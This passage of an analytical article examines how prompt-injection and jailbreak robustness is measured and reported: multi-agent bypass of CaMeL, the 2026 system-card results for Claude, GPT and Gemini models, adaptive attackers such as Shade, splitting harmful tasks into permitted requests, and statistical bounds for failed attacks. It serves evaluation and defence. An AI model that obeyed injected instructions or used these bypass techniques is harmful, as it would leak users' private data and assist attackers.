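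The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent passed text from a database to a second agent, which treated the message as its user's request and emailed private data to the attacker. The team then passed untrusted data through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner couldn't read. This restored control-flow integrity, and none of the 949 attacks succeeded on any of the five models.

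Some designs enforce rules that don't specify the whole plan, so the rules can still permit harmful actions. Progent, for example, has a language model write rules about which tool calls to allow. When Narisetty and colleagues tested it on a small Qwen model, it reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. A handwritten adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They did not try GCG or an attacker that improves its injections automatically.

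### Proof, threat model and cost

| Evidence | What it establishes | Threat model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed relaxed attack | Prompts probably fail too, if the relaxed search was close to optimal | Any prompt the relaxed set contains | Access to the weights, and many inconclusive results |
| Certificate | No change within the limit alters the certified verdict | A few changed tokens, a short suffix, or attacks that meet an assumption | Many checks per prompt, often on incomplete text |
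| System design | Untrusted text can't add actions to the plan or break enforced policies | Indirect prompt injection, with a trusted user and correct software | Fewer completed tasks and more computation |

For agents, system design offers the broadest guarantee, because it holds for injections of any length or wording. System design does little against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker and the harm is in the text itself. Certificates apply to jailbreaks but cover too few changes to the prompt to rule out that a reworded request would succeed. A failed relaxed attack could provide evidence about requests in any wording, but current models seldom withstand such attacks.

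## How evaluations should report a failed attack

Few AI products come with a certificate or a design that rules out attacks, so customers and regulators mostly have to rely on the attack success rates that developers publish in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

### What developers published in 2026

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes five tests of indirect prompt injection on Fable 5.1, the public version of the model. Anthropic announced Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

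Two of the five tests reuse old attacks. In one, the security firm Gray Swan replays 1,804 attacks from public competitions, using a benchmark it created with model developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The second test runs attacks from tests of an older model, Opus 4.7, against browser agents. The remaining three tests use Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. For coding agents, Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the new ones. Gray Swan later built a stronger version by training it longer on more varied attacks.

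| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken with injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition attacks | 15 | 0.1% | 1.0% | Not included |
| Browser, attacks from Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Computer use, Shade | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Coding, original Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
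| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

The two coding tests used the same 40 scenarios and the same number of attempts, so the difference comes from the attacker. The difference was even larger for another model, Opus 5, where the original attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the stronger one in 90.93%.

Anthropic calls the stronger attacker's threat model "highly permissive" because the attacker optimized against the scenarios used in the test. It adds that real attackers usually don't know the target deployment and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. These are good reasons not to treat the 90.93% success rate as a forecast of real attacks. But the original attacker had the same advantages, so those advantages don't explain why its success rate was so much lower.

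Opus 5 looked more robust than Fable 5.1 under the original attacker but less robust under the stronger one. The ranking reversed partly because Fable 5.1 passes a request to the older Opus 4.8 when a classifier flags it as related to cyberattacks. In the stronger coding test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests, and all the successful attacks came from those answers. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but this isn't a clean test of Fable 5.1 because the classifier determined which requests it answered.

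#### Jailbreaks

To test for jailbreaks, Anthropic used a language model without safety training as an automated attacker. It could call the target up to 400 times per task, see which requests the safeguards blocked, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A program checked whether the attacker had achieved a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files in a simulated environment. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as its predecessor, Fable 5.

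An outside company, Trajectory Labs, also spent about 74 hours attacking the safeguards by hand and sent over 6,500 requests. Its testers did not get a working exploit from start to finish "using Fable 5.1 alone", but a real attacker could use another model for the missing steps. The testers reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic found that one of these only involved identifying and fixing a vulnerability, which its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into smaller requests that the policy also allows. Whether those ten count as successes depends on whether the test is meant to measure policy violations or assistance to an attacker.

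Overall, Anthropic claims to have found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. To qualify, a jailbreak would have to be easy to find, easy to turn into an attack, useful for many tasks and far more capable than the attacker's existing tools. The claim therefore does not rule out less serious jailbreaks, even many of them, and Anthropic says it does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

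Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every reported prompt injection test. This is reassuring only to the extent that Opus 5 was robust, but the stronger Shade attacker had broken Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios.

#### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, a model it trained to carry out attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded on GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, compared with 3.77% of indirect attacks. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.32% of the time on Terra and 2.94% on Luna, the other two versions. These rates are shares of attempts, so they don't show how many cases the attacker could break.

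OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate could be lower than the remaining 8.5%, because some of those replies may have been useless to an attacker. In its safety overview, OpenAI bases its claim of greater robustness on offline tests and a programme of "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". If a developer fixes the jailbreaks that testers find and then retests the model with the same ones, the new score mostly measures the fixes. A report should therefore state which attacks the developer had already trained against.

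A report should name the attacker because the result can depend on it. When Kurakin and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon, attacks by weaker Gemini models failed, but attacks by Argon itself sometimes succeeded. For the related model Gemini 4 Carbon, PromptArmor describes its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark on which any attack succeeds. It uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. If PromptArmor is right, a tester who used any other known benchmark would have found no successful attacks on a model that attackers can hijack.

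### A government test from January 2025

Government testers had already found that attack success depends on the attacker. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one, developed with red-teamers from the institute's UK counterpart, succeeded 81%. Repeating attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

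The 11% would have been a poor estimate of the agent's vulnerability even if the institute had measured it perfectly. Repeating attacks raised the success rate less than the new attack did, but it still turned many apparent failures into successes.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons of attack success rates either compare different quantities or use measurements with low validity. Anthropic's system cards contain examples of both problems.

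The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. The Fable 5.1 system card reports 4.8%, but by then Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its results and had begun to include replies from fallback models. A reader comparing the two figures could wrongly conclude that Opus 5 had become less robust.

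The same benchmark also compares different kinds of system. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection but with their ordinary blocking classifiers. It tested other developers' models through their public services, which may or may not have extra safeguards. The strongest of those, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, compared with 1.0% for Fable 5.1. The gap is large, but the comparison is partly between products whose safeguards may differ, not just between models.

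A labelling error can lower an evaluation's validity. Gray Swan found that earlier runs marked "without thinking" had let Claude 5 models reason before they answered, because a default setting had changed. In the corrected results in Anthropic's newer system card, the stronger coding attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5 was 19.47% with thinking and 40.30% without, so this kind of error could roughly halve the reported rate.

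In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judges add noise throughout an evaluation, and can together make it impossible to compare attacks or defences fairly. Rando and colleagues argue that attacks on language models are also less clearly defined than attacks on image classifiers, and harder to defend against and evaluate. An image attack may change each pixel by only a stated number of colour levels, but people can disagree about whether a reply is harmful. Testers can't settle that disagreement through better reporting, but they can state which definition of harm they used.

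### What a report should contain

A useful report of a failed attack lets the reader work out what the attack could have found. Most of the items below also improve reports of successful attacks, but they matter more for failed ones because the reader has no working example to inspect.

#### Threat model and access

The report should state what the attacker wants, what text they can write, and what they can see and know about the system. It should also identify the exact system, including the model version, reasoning setting, tools, safeguards and any fallback model. For Fable 5.1, adding injection safeguards reduced the stronger Shade attacker's per-attempt success rate from 56.87% to 12.80%.

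The report should also state the type of task. VentureBeat reports that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A claim based on the coding result that "Opus 4.6 resists prompt injection" would have been wrong for the graphical interface.

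#### Search methods and the steps they could not handle

For each search, the report should name the method, the attacking model and version, and what the search optimized. It should state whether the search adapted to this target or reused attacks from another. It should also disclose any training on the test scenarios.

If the search used gradients, the report should state which steps it differentiated through and which it did not. For an agent, the entry might read: "The search maximized the probability of one sentence announcing the tool call. It did not differentiate through sampled reasoning, tool results or later turns." A reader can then see that the failure may apply only to that sentence. For a diffusion language model, the report should give the number of random masks per estimate and the denoising steps that the loss covered. If the tester used another search to cover the missing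 steps, the report should give that search's result separately.

Evaluations should also report how many attacks never ran properly. If the attacking model returns nothing or refuses, as it often did in the experiments by Hofer and colleagues, the search shouldn't count as one that the target resisted.

#### Budget and success rates

The report should give the number of attempts, the computation or money spent, the hours of human work, and any earlier training of the attacker. It should also give success per attempt and within N attempts, preferably as a curve of success against budget.

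The success rate for a single attempt can't replace a curve showing success by number of attempts, because the rest of the curve can't be calculated from it. In a test reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt in every case had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have reached 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The actual rate rose more slowly, probably because some cases were much harder than others.

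If no attack succeeds, the curve stays flat at zero and gives little evidence about what a larger budget would do. The tester should then show the same curve for a vulnerable control. If the judge gives partial credit, the report can also show whether the best score on the real target was still rising when the budget ran out.

#### Judge error

Testers often review the outputs marked as successes by hand to remove false positives. This check can't correct a null result, where the judge may have marked a real success as a failure.

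After a null result, evaluators have to divide the upper bound on the true success rate by T, the share of real successes that the judge detects. If the judge detects 70% of them, an upper bound of 1.0% becomes 1.4%.

Reading a random sample of failed runs is a slow way to estimate how often the judge misses a successful attack. If a tester reads 100 of them and finds no missed successes, up to 3% of the failed runs could still contain one, which is three times the bound the tester hoped to report. A faster method is to give the judge known successes and count how many it recognizes. These should include awkward cases, such as an agent that sends the right data in an unusual format.

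#### Positive controls

The report should include positive controls, which are tests where the attack should succeed. These should cover the same system without its defence, as well as planted vulnerabilities. Readers can use the results to estimate how often the attack finds vulnerabilities that exist, and adjust the bound to account for those it misses. For an agent, the report should also say how often the agent achieves the attacker's goals when the user asks for them.

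Some outside testers can't run the most useful control, which is to repeat the attack with the developer's blocking classifiers off. Anthropic now requires external evaluations to keep its classifiers on, for security reasons. The testers can measure the product that users get, but they can't tell whether their attack would have worked on the model alone. The developer could run that control for them and publish the result.

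#### The upper bound and its assumptions

If no attack succeeds in n independent cases, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large, before any correction for sensitivity. In the browser test of Fable 5.1 with safeguards, no attack succeeded in 110 scenarios, so the bound is about 2.7%. Anthropic made ten attempts per scenario, but attempts on the same scenario mostly test the same weakness. The 2.7% is therefore a better bound on the share of similar scenarios that these attacks could break than the 0.27% from treating all 1,100 attempts as independent.

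Even 110 different scenarios may not be independent. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same attack many times. In the research that the article covers, training agents on more prompt injections left them easier to hijack. A test set built from such a collection could also contain far fewer independent cases than its size suggests. If 300 cases came from 30 templates with ten variations each, and each template's variations always succeeded or failed together, the bound would be 9.5% instead of 1.0%.

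The formula also assumes that the tester drew the cases at random from a larger set. The browser scenarios were hand-picked, so the 2.7% doesn't apply to any well-defined set. The figure still shows how little 110 cases could establish under ideal conditions. The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 rested on a browser test with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. Under the same assumptions, the bound would be 2.3%, which is much too high to call the problem solved.

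Claims about several layers of safeguards need a similar check. Anthropic combines a probe that inspects incoming text with a classifier that checks outgoing actions, and says an attacker would have to defeat both independently. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when their errors are unrelated, but 10% do when they miss the same attacks. An evaluator should attack the combined system rather than multiply the two rates.

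### An example of a complete report

The table shows a report on an invented office assistant. All the numbers are made up.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Assistant that reads email and files and can send email, version 2.1, injection filter on, no fallback model |
| Threat model | An outsider can plant up to 300 words in one email or file, and wants the assistant to send private data to an outside address |
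| Access | Model weights, complete records of test runs, no scores from the filter |
| Cases | 300 pairs of user task and attacker goal, drawn at random from 4,000 after removing near-duplicates |
| Gradient search | GCG, aimed at one sentence announcing the email; ten injections per case |
| Steps GCG did not handle | Sampled reasoning, the injection filter, tool calls and every turn after the first |
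| Other search | A language model that revises injections after reading each complete run; 40 attempts per case |
| Success per attempt | 0 of 15,000 |
| Success within 50 attempts | 0 of 300 cases |
| Judge | A program that checks outgoing email; it recognized 58 of 60 known successes |
| Control without the filter | The language-model search broke 10 of 60 cases after one attempt, 27 after ten, 34 after 20 and 36 after 40; GCG broke six, all of which the other search also broke |
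| Planted vulnerabilities | The two searches together found 25 of 50 |
| Ability to do the harm | The assistant completed 57 of 60 attacker goals when the user asked for them |
| 95% upper bound | 1.0% of cases, for these searches at this budget |

With n = 300, the formula gives 0.99%. Correcting for the judge's two misses raises this only to 1.03%. Sensitivity matters more, because the searches found only half of the planted vulnerabilities. Up to 2.0% of cases could therefore contain a natural weakness as hard to find as the planted ones. That figure needs no further correction for the judge, because the same program scored the planted cases and its misses are already part of the 50%.

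In the control runs without the filter, GCG broke only a tenth of the cases and none that the language-model search had missed, so its failure on the real system adds very little evidence of robustness. The language-model search was reasonably effective. Its success rate in the controls was still rising slightly between 20 and 40 attempts, and it might need many more to get past the filter.

A fair summary would be: "Two searches, with 50 attempts per case, broke none of 300 cases. We are 95% confident that these searches would break at most about 1% of the cases on our list." A headline such as "The assistant is robust to prompt injection" would be a much broader claim, because it would also cover human attackers, better attacking models, longer injections and goals that were not on the list.

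Even if only 1% of cases were vulnerable, an attacker who could try 100 different cases would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that worked. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much harm a successful attack would do and whether the operator would notice the earlier failed attempts.

### Cost, disclosure and comparability

These controls and checks add work, which is the most obvious objection to them. In the invented example, the two attack controls use 110 cases, which adds about 37% to the number of cases to attack. Controls can take less work per case than the main test, because the tester can stop once an attack succeeds. The judge and ability checks need no search.

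A tester who can't run 300 cases can run 60 and report an upper bound of 4.9%. The same 15,000 attempts could also be divided among 60 cases, 250 each, which would make the attack on each case stronger but the statistical bound wider. A company worried about one very harmful action might prefer more attempts per case, while a company with many different users might want more cases. The report only has to state which choice the tester made. Most of the remaining items, such as the model version and the attack budget, take almost no effort to record.

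Disclosure is a more serious concern, since a detailed description of a successful attack can help criminals. But developers can report the items above without publishing any prompts, because those items cover only the test's design and numbers. Anthropic's system card, for example, gives the budget, scenario count and training history of the Shade attacker without including an injection. If even the method is sensitive, a developer can show the attacks to a government institute or an outside evaluator and publish the numbers they confirm.

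A developer can also state how narrow a result is without revealing the attack technique. In July 2026, Anthropic brought back Fable 5 with a new classifier after US export controls had forced its withdrawal. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocked the jailbreak technique that had prompted the controls "in over 99% of cases". Readers can tell that this figure covers one technique without knowing what the technique is. It would help to know how many cases there were, whether the attacker could retry, and whether the test included variations designed to get past the new classifier.

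Other researchers can't reproduce an unpublished attack or check whether its test cases were near-duplicates. Publishing every attack, however, would let developers train on the published attacks and score well on them without resisting new ones. A benchmark can publish some of its cases and keep the rest private, but someone independent then has to check that the private cases are sound.

An attack adapted to each system tests that system better. The hardest objection is that results for different systems then come from different attacks, which makes them difficult to compare. A fixed set of attacks gives every model the same test, but it tends to favour models that the attackers had not targeted. Anthropic notes that models included in Gray Swan's competitions usually do worse on the resulting benchmark, because participants tailored many of the attacks to them. It therefore reports results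 only for models that were not in the competitions. This removes one unfair advantage, but leaves a comparison in which no model faces attacks adapted to it.

Developers can publish both kinds of result and label them. The fixed set shows whether a new model has fixed known weaknesses, and the adaptive test shows what a determined attacker can still find. To compare models, an evaluator can give the same attacking system the same budget for each target and let it adapt to each one separately. This is fairer than comparing each developer's own figures, though the attacker may still be better suited to one target than another. Repeating the comparison with a different attacker would show whether the ranking depends on the attacker, as it did for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.
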